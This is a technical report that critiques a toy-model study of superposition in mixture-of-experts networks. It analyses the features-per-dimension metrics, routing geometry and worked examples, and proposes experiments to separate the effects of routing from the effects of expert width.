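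The number of features per dimension is also closely linked to the superposition score. A lower bound on overlap that Shi and colleagues review implies that the average score of stored features of length 1 is at least the number of features per dimension minus 1. Antipodal pairs (two features per dimension, score 1) and triangles (one and a half features per dimension, score 1/2) meet this bound exactly.

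The count can be wrong when the feature vectors' norms differ from 1. The network with 160 features and 20 dimensions has 8 features per dimension, but its squared norms of 1.40 would make the result 11.2. Vectors shorter than 1 make the result too low. The two-feature tutorial notebook gives the weights [0.7, −0.7] as a possible result of training, and their squares sum to 0.98. Chaudhari and colleagues draw a line at 1 on their graph to mark monosemantic representation, and this network would fall just below it even though its two features share a dimension.

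Other ways of counting make different errors. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) also uses the squared Frobenius norm per dimension, but treats a feature as represented if its norm is at least 0.01. A feature with a norm of 0.05 counts in full, although it adds only 0.0025 to the sum of squares. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) instead takes the exponential of the entropy of the features' shares. Four equal shares count as four features, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 count as about 1.4. If each share is a feature's part of the total squared norm, lengthening all the vectors by the same factor does not change the count. This would be useful in a mixture-of-experts model, where vectors can be long for reasons unrelated to the number of features.

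### Features stored in several experts

When several experts store the same feature, the whole-model measures count each copy separately. Suppose four experts with five dimensions each store the same five features at right angles. The total dimensionality is 20, and there is one feature per dimension. Both figures would be the same if the experts stored twenty different features between them.

Chaudhari and colleagues interpret a value close to 1 as meaning that the model learns about as many features as it has dimensions in total. This is correct only if the experts store different features, and routing can make it useful for several experts to store the same one. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* examines such duplication in a related design, which splits a sparse autoencoder (a tool for extracting features from a network's activity) into routed experts.

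Publishing two numbers would settle this question for the toy model: how many different features have a substantial norm in at least one expert, and how many copies of each there are on average.

### How the gate weights affect the count

For the whole model, Chaudhari and colleagues define features per dimension as

(1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖²_F / m

The paper describes pₑ in two ways that are not equivalent. One is the probability that the model uses expert e. These probabilities add up to k across the experts, because k experts process each input. The other is the average of the expert's gate weight wₑ, the rescaled share that multiplies its output. These averages add up to 1.

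With even routing, the formula gives the average number of features per dimension across experts under the first definition, and that average divided by k under the second. Suppose every expert in the three models of the main comparison has 2 features per dimension. Under the first definition, all three models score 2. Under the second, the model with four experts (k = 1) scores 2, the one with ten (k = 2) scores 1, and the one with twenty (k = 5) scores 0.4. Superposition would then seem to fall as the number of experts rises, even though every expert has the same number of features per dimension.

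Dividing by k can still be right, because the gate weights also change the norms. With two equally weighted experts, a feature that only one of them stores needs a squared norm of 2. With k = 5, equal gate weights of 0.2 and zero biases, such a feature needs a squared norm of 5 (worked out here), and dividing by 5 corrects for the extra length. But if all five active experts store the feature, their contributions add up to the right value with a squared norm of 1 in each, so dividing by 5 makes the count five times too low.

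The table gives the results for experts with one hidden dimension that each store one feature, so that the correct number of stored directions per dimension is always 1:

| Active experts that store the feature | Squared norm in each | Result if the pₑ add up to 5 | Result if the pₑ add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Neither definition is right in every row. The first overcounts when few active experts share a feature, and the second undercounts when many do. The second definition's possible error grows with k, from none in the model with four experts to a factor of two with ten and a factor of five with twenty, so it could produce an apparent decline in the count as the number of experts grows, or exaggerate a real one. The first definition's possible error goes the other way and could hide part of a decline. The comparison between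 the dense model and the one with four experts is unaffected, because with k = 1 the gate weight is always 1 and the two definitions agree.

Real gate weights also vary from input to input. If an expert's weight is 0.1 half the time and 0.3 the other half, regardless of the feature's value, the squared norm that minimises the error is 4 instead of 5. A router that favours the right expert has a larger effect. If the router gives an expert a weight of 0.6 whenever that expert's feature is present, a squared norm of about 1.7 is enough. Dividing that by 5 gives 0.33, which is too low even though no other expert has a copy. The norm depends on the gate weight on inputs that contain the feature, which an average over the whole batch does not capture.

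Longer vectors also distort the superposition score. An antipodal pair with squared norms of 5 has a score of 5 instead of 1, while each feature's dimensionality stays at 1/2. Scores are therefore not directly comparable between models with different values of k. This does not affect the phase diagrams, which all use k = 1.

To know which row of the table applies, a reader would need the definition of pₑ in the code, the squared norm of each feature in each expert, and the number of active experts that store a feature when it is present. A more direct measure is also possible. For each feature, one could take the inputs that contain it and average the sum

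Σₑ wₑ ‖Wᵢᵉ‖²

over the active experts. With zero biases, this is the strength at which the model returns a feature that appears alone. It equals 1 in every row of the table, so counting the features with a value near 1 counts each of them once, however many copies there are. The value would drop to 0.5 for a feature that half of its inputs miss because the router sends them to experts that do not store it.

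### Low superposition and single neurons

"Monosemantic" normally describes a neuron that responds to only one feature. Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge this, but use "more monosemantic" to mean that a model, expert or feature shows less superposition. Neurons can respond to more than one feature even when there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that lie along the axes of a plane, one per neuron. Rotating them by 45° gives directions of roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons respond to both features. But the directions are still at right angles, so each feature has a superposition score of 0 and a dimensionality of 1.

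Such a rotation doesn't change any of the measures in this section, because they depend only on lengths and dot products. It doesn't change the toy model's outputs either, because each expert applies its ReLU to the reconstructed features and not to the hidden values, so no orientation of the hidden space is better than another. Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for layers where something, such as an activation function, makes individual coordinates special. An expert's hidden layer in the toy model has no neurons in this sense, so a low superposition score there is not evidence that single neurons in a language model's experts will be easy to interpret.

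## How routing changes the inputs each expert sees

An expert trains only on the inputs the router sends it, and their statistics can differ from those of the whole dataset. A feature that is rare overall may appear in every input a particular expert receives. In the dense model, whether a feature was dropped or shared a dimension depended on how often features occur together. Routing changes that frequency within each expert, so it can also change which arrangement works best there.

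### Why each region is a convex cone

Write vₑ for expert e's row of the router matrix, so that the expert's score for input x is vₑ·x. The softmax does not change the order of the scores. With k = 1, expert e therefore receives x when

(vₑ − vⱼ)·x > 0 for every other expert j

A set of points is a convex cone if, for any two points x and y in the set and any positive numbers α and β, the point αx + βy is also in the set. To show that an expert's region has this property, suppose that expert e receives both x and y. Then for every other expert j,

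(vₑ − vⱼ)·(αx + βy) = α(vₑ − vⱼ)·x + β(vₑ − vⱼ)·y

Both terms on the right are positive, so expert e also receives αx + βy. Chaudhari and colleagues give essentially this proof in an appendix. Experts tie only on the boundaries between regions. These ties matter little except at the empty input, where every score is zero.

An input's overall strength therefore has no effect on which expert receives it. An expert that receives a feature on its own at strength 0.1 also receives it on its own at strength 0.9. This depends on the toy router having no biases. In *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*, Su, Gong and colleagues (2026) analyse routers that add a constant to each score. With k = 1, these routers' regions are still convex, but they need not be cones, so doubling an input can move it to a different expert.

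For larger k, the same argument applies to each set of k experts. The router selects a set when every expert in it outscores every expert outside it. These conditions are inequalities of the form (vᵢ − vⱼ)·x > 0, so the inputs routed to a set form a convex cone. An expert can belong to many sets, and its full region is the union of their cones. In the main comparison, each expert's region is one cone in the model with four experts (k = 1), up to 9 cones in the model with ten (k = 2), and up to 3,876 in the model with twenty (k = 5).

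A union of convex cones is often not convex. Su and colleagues illustrate this with three experts and k = 2, where an expert runs whenever its score is not the lowest of the three. Here is a version with two features (worked out here), in which the router rows are (0.4, 0.4), (1, 0) and (0, 1):

| Input | Score of expert 1 | Score of expert 2 | Score of expert 3 | Experts that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
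| (1, 0) | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 and 3 |

Expert 1 receives either feature when that feature appears alone, but not an equal blend of the two. This would be impossible with k = 1, so Chaudhari and colleagues warn that their account of which features belong to an expert may not hold for larger k.

### Blends of features

With k = 1, an input with only one active feature goes to the expert whose router weight for that feature is largest. The router therefore sorts the features into groups, one for each expert. If all the active features in an input belong to the same group, the input goes to that group's expert, whatever the features' strengths.

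This prevents one expert from handling features that appear alone while another handles the blends (worked out here). An expert that receives each feature alone must also receive their blends, so the second expert would get no inputs. If this split were possible, the first expert could use an antipodal pair, which returns each feature perfectly when it appears alone and makes errors only on blends. The second expert, with one hidden dimension, weights of (0.71, 0.71) and zero biases, would return the average of the two values for both features. Its squared error on blends would be (x₁ − x₂)²/2, which averages 1/12. With two equally important features, the total loss would be p²/12, or 0.021 at a density of 0.5, which is a quarter of the dense antipodal pair's loss.

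With two features, every input lies in the quarter of the plane where both values are zero or positive, and each expert's region is a wedge with its point at the origin. Two experts can divide this quarter-plane only with a single line through the origin, so either each expert receives the inputs where a different feature is active alone, along with the mixtures nearest to them, or one expert receives every input.

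### Two experts with one dimension each

This example has two equally important features with density p, and two experts with one hidden dimension each. The router rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each input goes to the expert for its larger feature. The calculations here and in the next two subsections were done for this report. They exclude empty inputs and set all biases to zero unless stated otherwise.

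Expert 1 receives two kinds of input. Feature 1 appears alone with probability p(1 − p), and both features are active with feature 1 larger with probability p²/2. Together these make up p(2 − p)/2 of all inputs. Feature 1 is active in every one of them, while feature 2 is active in a share of

(p²/2) / (p(2 − p)/2) = p/(2 − p)

At p = 0.1, feature 1's density rises from 0.1 in the whole dataset to 1 among the inputs that reach expert 1, while feature 2's falls from 0.1 to 0.053. The two features also occur together more often, in 5.3% of expert 1's inputs compared with 1% of the whole dataset.

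An antipodal pair has no benefit in this expert. In the dense model, the pair could return feature 2 when feature 2 appeared alone, but expert 1 never receives such an input. With W = [1, −1], the hidden value x₁ − x₂ is always positive, so the output for feature 2 is always zero, and storing feature 2 only makes the output for feature 1 too low. With W = [1, 0], the expert returns feature 1 exactly, and the only error is the missing feature 2.

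If each expert stores just its own feature, the model loses the smaller value whenever both features are active. The total loss is p²/6, exactly half that of the dense antipodal pair at every density. At p = 0.5, the losses are:

| Model | Active dimensions | Total dimensions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, one dimension, antipodal pair | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |
| Two experts, one feature each | 1 | 2 | 0.042 |
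| Dense, two dimensions | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The two experts perform better than the dense model with the same number of active dimensions but worse than the dense model with the same number of total dimensions, which also stores both features without superposition.

Unequal importance can change this division. Suppose feature 2 has an importance of 0.1, with p still at 0.5. Expert 2 receives the inputs in which feature 2 is larger. Dropping feature 1 adds 0.021 to this expert's loss, while dropping feature 2 adds 0.015. With zero biases, expert 2 therefore has a lower loss if it stores feature 1, even though feature 2 is active in every input it receives. Both experts then store feature 1, and neither stores feature 2. So the expert that receives a feature most often may not store it.

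### Why the best direction tilts

Storing one feature per expert is not quite optimal, even when the features are equally important. Expert 1 receives feature 2 only when feature 1 is larger, so a high value of feature 1 is weak evidence for a high value of feature 2. The expert can therefore do slightly better by giving feature 2 a small weight with the same sign as feature 1's.

When both weights are positive, the ReLU never has a negative number to remove. The task is then to find the line through the origin that lies closest to the expert's inputs, as in principal component analysis without subtracting the mean. The line depends on three averages, each counted only over the inputs that expert 1 receives:

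- average of x₁²: p(1 − p)/3 + p²/4
- average of x₂²: p²/12
- average of x₁x₂: p²/8

The best direction has length 1 and makes an angle φ with feature 1's own axis. The standard formula for the leading direction in two dimensions gives

tan(2φ) = 2(p²/8) / (p(1 − p)/3 + p²/4 − p²/12) = 3p/(4 − 2p)

Expert 2 tilts by the same angle towards feature 1. The tilt grows as blends become more common:

| Density p | Feature 2's density in expert 1 | Tilt | Loss without the tilt | Loss with the tilt |
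|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 2° | 0.0017 | 0.0016 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 13° | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 1 | 28° | 0.167 | 0.033 |

At p = 0.5, expert 1's weights are about (0.97, 0.23). For the input (0.8, 0.6), the output is (0.89, 0.21) and the squared error is 0.16, compared with 0.36 without the tilt toward feature 2. But for the input (0.8, 0), the output for feature 2 is 0.18 instead of zero, which raises the squared error from 0 to 0.03. The output for feature 2 comes mostly from feature 1, so it is closer to a guess than a measurement. Adding biases would reduce the loss at this density to 0.025 or less.

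The tilt also affects the measures of superposition. At p = 0.5, feature 2 has a squared norm of only 0.05 in expert 1, but its superposition score is 0.95 because feature 1's much longer vector lies in the same direction. Feature 1's score is 0.05. Expert 1 hardly stores feature 2, but someone looking only at the scores could conclude that it stores the feature in heavy superposition. At p = 0.1, the tilt is small enough to ignore.

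### A third expert on the diagonal

A third expert can handle blends of the two features separately. The experts for feature 1 and feature 2 stay on their own axes, and the third has weights of (0.71, 0.71), which point along the diagonal. If each row of the router matches its expert's direction, the third expert receives the inputs in which the two features have similar values.

When both features are active, let u be the smaller value divided by the larger. An expert on an axis loses the smaller value, so its squared error is u² times the square of the larger value. The diagonal expert's squared error is (1 − u)²/2 times the square of the larger value. The two errors are equal at u = √2 − 1, about 0.41, which is also where this router switches between the experts. If the two values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then u is also uniform on that range, and the average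 square of the larger value is 1/2. Averaging the errors on each side of the boundary gives a total loss of about 0.029p².

At p = 0.5 the loss is 0.007, compared with 0.042 for two experts without the tilt. Yet the diagonal expert looks superposed, with each feature having a squared norm, superposition score and dimensionality of 1/2. The expert's hidden value cannot show which feature is larger, but this matters little because the router sends it inputs in which the two values are similar. The hidden value only needs to represent their overall strength.

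In this example, adding an expert lowers the loss and introduces superposition, which the original two experts did not have. The features-per-dimension metric would not show this change, because the squared norms in the diagonal expert add up to 1, as they do in an expert that stores a single feature.

Chaudhari and colleagues trained models of this size, with two features and three experts of one dimension each. They show three runs that differ only in how they initialised the weights:

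| Where the inputs went | Loss |
|---|---|
| All inputs to one expert | 0.08 |
| Most to one expert, and a small portion in which feature 1 is active to another | 0.04 |
| One expert for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for both together | 0.025 |

They report the same tendency with two to seven experts, and lower losses in models that spread the inputs more widely. In the best of the three runs, one expert specialises in blends, as in the calculation. The convex regions allow this because blends lie between the two single-feature inputs.

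The third run's split may not be the best one. If the diagonal expert receives every blend, including those in which one feature is barely present, the loss at p = 0.5 is 0.021 (calculated for this report), three times the loss with the boundary at u = 0.41. At that density, feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone and both together each make up a quarter of all inputs, and the rest are empty. A router that only equalized the number of non-empty inputs per expert would therefore put the boundary in the worse place. The loss of 0.021 is close to the 0.025 that Chaudhari and colleagues measured, but they do not give the feature density for these runs, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

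### Whether training finds a good split

These calculations start from a sensible router, which training may not produce. With k = 1 and zero biases, the problem closely resembles one that statisticians have studied under the name K-subspaces. The aim there is to divide a set of points into K groups and fit a low-dimensional subspace to each, so that the points lie as close as possible to their group's subspace. As Lipor, Hong and colleagues (2017) explain in *Subspace Clustering using Ensembles of K-Subspaces*, the usual method alternates between two steps:

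1. Assign each point to its nearest subspace.
2. Refit each subspace to its points by principal component analysis.

The two tilted experts are a stable solution under this method. Refitting does not change either expert's direction, and the boundary stays at x₁ = x₂ because the two directions are mirror images.

The method never makes the fit worse, but it can settle on a poor solution, and the result depends heavily on the starting point. Lipor and colleagues tested it on noise-free points from four three-dimensional subspaces of a 100-dimensional space. Clustering based on a single run put 61% of the points in the wrong group, while combining 50 runs left no errors. People who use K-subspaces therefore tend to restart it many times and keep the best result. Chaudhari and colleagues similarly keep the best of ten models for their phase diagrams, but ten attempts may not be enough to find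 the best split.

Also, when k = 1, reconstruction error cannot train the toy model's router if the code uses rescaled weights, for the reason Molavi and colleagues give. K-subspaces does not have this problem because its assignments follow directly from the current subspaces.

A linear router cannot always reproduce the nearest-subspace rule. It can match the rule exactly when experts have one dimension and positive weights of length 1, because the nearest direction is then the one with the largest dot product with x. For larger experts, the rule compares the lengths of x's projections onto planes or higher-dimensional subspaces. These lengths are not linear in x, and the resulting regions need not be convex.

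### Many features at once

In the two-feature example, routing made one feature present in all of an expert's inputs. The effect is weaker when many features are active together. Suppose there are 100 equally common features and four experts, with k = 1. Each expert has a group of 25 features, and its router row has a 1 for each feature in the group and a 0 for the rest. An input then goes to the expert whose group has the largest total. The approximate densities, worked out here with empty inputs shared evenly, are:

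| Overall density | Active features per input | Density of the expert's own features | Density of other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.004 |

At an overall density of 0.01, an expert's own features appear in its inputs about eight times as often as other features do. At 0.1, they appear slightly less than twice as often, and about six of the ten active features in a typical input belong to other groups. A router with random weights would probably separate the groups less well.

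A router assigns whole inputs to experts, so at a density of 0.1, all 100 features regularly appear in each expert's inputs. The expert must either store the features assigned to other experts or lose them. This complicates Chaudhari and colleagues' explanation for reduced superposition, in which a feature routed to an expert competes for space only with the other features assigned to that expert. Their explanation fits much better when inputs have only one or two active features.

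When experts store features from other groups, several experts hold copies of the same feature. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* reports such duplicates in sparse autoencoders with routed experts. It finds more of them as the number of experts rises, and estimates that strict duplicates reduce the autoencoder's capacity by up to 10%. With 16 experts, every pair of experts was more similar than random blocks of the same size from an ordinary autoencoder.

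Running several experts at once should reduce the need for copies, because an input that mixes two groups can go to both of their experts. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) tested this in the same kind of autoencoder by counting features whose direction nearly matched another feature's (cosine similarity above 0.9). Redundancy was high with one active expert and much lower with two or more. These autoencoders learn from the activity of real networks, where features are not independent, so the size of the effect may differ in the toy model.

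### One expert for every set of features

The construction described earlier, which gives every possible set of *a* features its own expert, avoids both superposition and lost features as long as no input has more than *a* active features. But it needs about 75 million experts for 100 features with up to five active.

Chaudhari and colleagues give the number of experts as the number of ways to choose m features from n, where m is the number of dimensions in each expert. This matches their construction only if m = *a*. With ten dimensions per expert, their formula gives about 17 trillion experts. But larger experts should reduce the number needed, because an expert that stores ten features at right angles covers 252 sets of five.

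Finding the smallest number of experts is a known problem in combinatorics. A covering design is a collection of equally large blocks of items, chosen so that every set of a given smaller size lies inside at least one block. Gordon, Kuperberg and colleagues, in *Asymptotically optimal covering designs*, give a simple lower bound on the number of blocks, which is the number of sets to cover divided by the number that each block covers. For 100 features with up to five active, this gives (worked out here):

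| Dimensions per expert | Minimum number of experts | Minimum total dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 376,437,600 |
| 10 | 298,760 | 2,987,600 |
| 20 | 4,857 | 97,140 |
| 50 | 36 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

The true minimum may be higher in the middle rows. Gordon and colleagues show that, for fixed block and set sizes, some constructions come close to the bound as the number of items grows, but this does not guarantee that they come close at 100 items. The last row is a dense model with a dimension for every feature. Smaller experts reduce the number of active dimensions from 100 to as few as five, but they vastly increase the total number of dimensions.

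The limit on active features is also hard to meet. If each of the 100 features has a density of 0.01, only about 0.05% of inputs have more than five active features, but this rises to 38% at a density of 0.05 and 94% at 0.1. With this construction, a mixture-of-experts model can therefore avoid superposition when the data is very sparse, but the models that Chaudhari and colleagues trained on 100 features had at most 20 experts, far too few to work this way.

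## How expert count, top-k and feature sparsity change what is stored

Mixture-of-experts models may have less superposition because they can have several times as many neurons as a dense model for about the same computation. Elhage and colleagues thought that, for a fixed number of neurons, removing superposition would probably hurt performance a lot, because many features are very rare. Language models know about people whose names make up less than one in a million tokens, and a neuron reserved for one of them would be idle almost all the time. But Elhage and colleagues also argued that the basic limit on a model is computation, not the number of neurons. In a dense layer, every neuron runs on every input, so adding neurons adds computation. A mixture-of-experts layer runs only some of its experts on each input, so neurons for German text do not need to run on French text.

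Elhage and colleagues then imagined a model that uses compute only for active neurons. Suppose one neuron serves two independent features, each with a density of 0.1. It is active for 19% of inputs, while two dedicated neurons would be active for 10% each, or 20% in total (worked out here). The difference comes from the 1% of inputs that contain both features, and the shared neuron makes errors on those inputs anyway. Superposition would therefore save almost no compute. They describe superposition as exploiting a gap between the sparsity of neurons and the sparsity of features. Experts exploit the same gap and leave less of it for superposition, so mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition.

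They cautioned that experts save computation only if the neurons that are idle at the same time belong to the same block, and that the argument gave no new reason to expect mixture-of-experts models to be more capable. If anything, they thought superposition might explain why these models had helped less than people first hoped.

The argument compares two models that take the same amount of computation to run, one of which has more neurons in total. Chaudhari and colleagues measured storage by comparing models with the same total number of hidden dimensions, which is a different test.

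### Three small experts and one dense layer

The smaller experiment has 20 features of decreasing importance, each with a density of 0.1. The dense model has six hidden dimensions and stored ten features, or about 1.7 per dimension. The mixture-of-experts model has three experts with two dimensions each, with one expert active at a time (k = 1), and stored eight features, or about 1.3 per dimension. Both models therefore used superposition. In the mixture-of-experts model, features interfered only with others in the same expert, which must be true when k = 1 because the other experts do not run.

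A difference of two features is small. If the dense model stored the ten most important features and the experts stored the top eight, the two extra features would account for only 3% of the total importance (calculated for this report), so storing or dropping them would have little effect on the training loss.

Training settings can also matter more than this. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features from a 64-dimensional projection. Changing only the learning rate produced models with the same loss but very different numbers of neurons that responded to a single feature. In the most monosemantic of these models, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one such neuron. Chaudhari and colleagues measure overlap between directions rather than the responses of single neurons, but the result is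 still a reason not to conclude much from a small difference between two trained models.

### One hundred equally important features

For the main comparison, Chaudhari and colleagues trained four models, each with 20 hidden dimensions, on 100 equally important features at a range of feature sparsities. At each sparsity, features per dimension fell as the number of experts rose, from the dense model to the model with twenty experts.

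They attribute this to network sparsity, the ratio k/E. But that ratio barely changes between the three mixture-of-experts models, and it is the same for the models with four and twenty experts:

| Model | k/E | Active dimensions | Multiplications in the experts | Multiplications in the router | Dense width at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, m = 20 | – | 20 | 4,000 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 experts, m = 5, k = 1 | 0.25 | 5 | 1,000 | 400 | 7 |
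| 10 experts, m = 2, k = 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 800 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 20 experts, m = 1, k = 5 | 0.25 | 5 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 15 |

This report calculates the last four columns for one input. Each active dimension needs 100 multiplications to compress the input and 100 to reconstruct it, and the router needs 100 for each expert.

The four-expert and twenty-expert models have the same share of active experts, so that share cannot explain the difference between them. From the first to the second, E rises from 4 to 20, k rises from 1 to 5 and m falls from 5 to 1, all at once. The way the features-per-dimension formula handles k could also create part of the decline. Comparing the dense model with the four-expert model avoids that problem, because k = 1. This comparison is the most reliable part of the result, although the two models differ in the width of their hidden spaces as well as in routing.

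### What the experts lose in reconstruction

The dense model also had the lowest loss at every feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, averaged over five runs. The gap narrowed as the number of experts rose.

Whether this gap is large depends on the scale of the loss. At a density of 0.1, a model that stores nothing and always outputs each feature's average has a loss of 3.08 if the errors are summed over all 100 features, or 0.031 if they are averaged (calculated for this report). A gap of 0.08 would be minor compared with the summed loss but larger than the entire averaged loss. Chaudhari and colleagues plot the logarithm of the average loss. If the gap is a difference between natural logarithms, the experts' loss is 3% to 8% higher. If the logarithms are base 10, it is 7% to 20% higher.

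In Chaudhari and colleagues' experiments, the models with less superposition reconstructed the input less well at equal total dimensions. This contradicts their suggestion that network sparsity may make models more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". Elhage and colleagues point out that penalizing the size of the hidden values is enough to remove superposition from a dense toy model, which has no experts, but that this raises the loss. In their survey of the field, Shi and colleagues found no method that reduces superposition while keeping a model's capability fixed.

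The comparison is also hard on the experts, because the dense model has four to five times as many active dimensions. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Take 100 features with a density of 0.1, and suppose that every dimension in every model holds one antipodal pair. For the experts, suppose also that the router uses the four groups of 25 features from the earlier example, and that each expert stores ten features from its own group. The summed losses, worked out here, are:

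| Model | Active dimensions | Total dimensions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stored | 0 | 0 | 3.08 |
| Dense, m = 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.79 |
| 4 experts, m = 5, k = 1 | 5 | 20 | about 2.5 |
| Dense, m = 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.92 |

All the models that store anything hold exactly two features per dimension, but their losses differ widely. The experts do better than the dense model with the same number of active dimensions and worse than the one with the same total number. Both results could also hold for the trained models, but of the two dense models, Chaudhari and colleagues trained only the wider one on this task. It is therefore unclear whether the experts perform worse than a dense model that uses the same computation. By the 2022 argument, that dense model would have about five dimensions, or seven if the router's computation is counted.

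The narrowing gap fits this explanation. The model with twenty experts does about twice as much computation per input as the one with four, and nearly all of the increase is in the router. It also has more parameters and far more possible combinations of experts. Any of these differences could lower its loss without changing how the experts store features.

By the same calculation, it is unclear why experts would hold fewer features at all. In the model with four experts, each expert has five dimensions, and each of the 25 features in its group appears in about 15% of its inputs. If one of these features already has a dimension to itself, adding a second in the opposite direction removes an error of about 0.05 and adds interference of about 0.01, so sharing is clearly worthwhile. Routing keeps features in different experts from interfering with each other, but with this many features per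 expert, there is still reason to share dimensions within each expert. If a trained model of this size stored only about one feature per dimension, incomplete training or the way features were counted would be a more likely cause than routing.

### How width limits an expert

Narrow hidden spaces could explain some of the decline. In one dimension, a feature's direction is either positive or negative. Two features can have opposite signs, but a third must share its sign with one of them, so one dimension holds at most two features without positive interference, regardless of routing.

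This is the simplest case of the limit of 2m features in m dimensions that makes antipodal pairs efficient. *Perron and Frobenius meet Carathéodory* (Naszódi and Polyanskii, 2019) gives a short proof of the limit, which goes back to Robert Rankin. Take r unit vectors whose pairwise dot products are zero or negative, and let G be the matrix of their dot products, with ones on the diagonal.

1. Let H be the identity matrix minus G. The diagonal of H is zero, and its other entries are zero or positive.
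2. G has rank at most m and no negative eigenvalues. H therefore has no eigenvalue above 1, and at least r − m of its eigenvalues are exactly 1.
3. The diagonal of H adds up to zero, so all its eigenvalues do too. The remaining m eigenvalues must add up to −(r − m).
4. By a theorem of Frobenius, a matrix with no negative entries has no eigenvalue larger in size than its largest positive one, which here is 1. None of the remaining m eigenvalues can be below −1, so r − m is at most m, and r is at most 2m.

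The proof depends only on the angles between features, so it still holds when gate weights make an expert's vectors longer.

All four models in the main comparison have this limit. Twenty dimensions can hold 40 features without positive interference, whether they form one space, four spaces of five dimensions or twenty of one. The models differ beyond 40 features. A wide space can have many weak positive overlaps, and a small negative bias can cancel the interference they cause when few features are active. A narrow space has to concentrate the same amount of overlap in fewer pairs of features.

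Guo and colleagues use a formula that makes this precise. For r features of length 1 in m dimensions, the average squared dot product between two features is at least

(r − m) / (m(r − 1))

At five features per dimension, which is what storing all 100 features in 20 dimensions would require, the square root of this minimum is (worked out here):

| Dimensions | Features | Typical overlap between two features |
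|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.00 |

Each feature's squared overlaps with the other features add up to at least 4 in every row. In 20 dimensions, these overlaps can be spread over 99 other features, so each can be small enough for a bias of about −0.2 to remove most of the interference from a single active feature, but in one dimension any two features overlap completely.

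A short calculation, also worked out here, shows that the squared feature lengths in an expert with one dimension add up to about 2 however sparse the features become, apart from the effect of gate weights. Suppose that the expert already stores an antipodal pair, and that features are so sparse that nearly all non-empty inputs contain just one. A third feature stored at full strength would be indistinguishable from the feature with the same sign. Each would activate the other's output, and their total error would be 2p/3, twice the p/3 from leaving the third feature out. The expert could instead store these two features more weakly. But if their squared lengths add up to 1, their total error is p/3 however that sum is divided, which is no better than leaving the third feature out.

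Wide dense models can store many features per dimension. The replication with 160 features in 20 dimensions reached eight. In the main comparison, the dense model could hold up to five per dimension, while each of the twenty experts can hold only about two. At high feature sparsity, the model with twenty experts might have fewer features per dimension simply because its experts are so narrow.

Evidence from dense models is mixed on how much width affects the number of features stored per dimension. Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features learned, as long as there are many more features than dimensions. However, they studied this with 30 dimensions, far more than the one to five in these experts. When Guo and colleagues varied only the width, the number of features per dimension changed. It stayed above 1 and peaked near the width at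 which the model first stores every feature.

For 100 features, their expression for that width, a log(n/a), equals about 23 at a density of 0.1 and about 5 at 0.01 (99% sparsity). These numbers are only a rough guide, because the formula is meant for much larger models and leaves out a constant factor. They suggest that at 99% sparsity a dense model with 20 dimensions would have room for every feature, but one with one or two dimensions would not. Wide and narrow models would then differ in features per dimension even without a router.

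### Runs that would separate the causes

Toy models are small enough that this confounding is easy to fix. Four sets of runs, all on the same 100 features and over the same range of feature sparsities, would do most of the work:

| What changes | Settings | Result that would point to routing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | m = 5, k = 1, with E = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 | Each expert stores fewer features as E rises |
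| Number of active experts | m = 1, E = 20, with k = 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 | Each expert stores more features as k rises |
| Width of a dense model | m = 1, 2 and 5, then 7, 9 and 15 | Experts store fewer features than dense models of the same width |
| Kind of router | Learned, fixed random weights, or random assignment | A learned router gives fewer features per expert than the other two |

In the first set, the model with one expert is a dense model with five dimensions. If adding experts of the same size doesn't change the number of features per dimension, then that number dropped between the dense model with 20 dimensions and the model with four experts because each expert is narrower. The loss should fall in this set either way, since each added expert brings five more dimensions.

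All models in the second set should use the original softmax shares as gate weights, as in *Switch Transformers*, so that the router can also learn from reconstruction error when k = 1. The count should come from how strongly the model returns each feature, which avoids the choice between the two ways of dividing by k. Changing k also changes the number of active dimensions, so no comparison can vary k alone. A full grid would help. With three values each of E, m and k, ten feature sparsities and five runs per setting, it would require 1,350 very small models.

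The dense models with one, two and five dimensions have the same width as single experts. Those with seven, nine and fifteen dimensions use as much computation as the three mixture-of-experts models, including the router, so they can be used to test the 2022 argument, which compares models at equal computation.

In the last set, a router with fixed random weights differs from random assignment because it still sends similar inputs to the same expert, so each expert trains on its own region of the input space. Under random assignment, every expert receives the same mix of features as the whole dataset. With k = 1, each expert then trains exactly like a dense model of its own width, but on less data. Comparing these two cases would show whether dividing the inputs by content matters, and comparing the fixed router with the learned one would show whether learning the division matters. Jermyn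 and colleagues tried a simpler way to save computation, removing connections from a dense network in a fixed random pattern. Removing even a modest number raised the loss so much that ordinary dense layers did better for the same computation. Their pattern was the same for every input, so the result does not rule out savings from a router that responds to the input.

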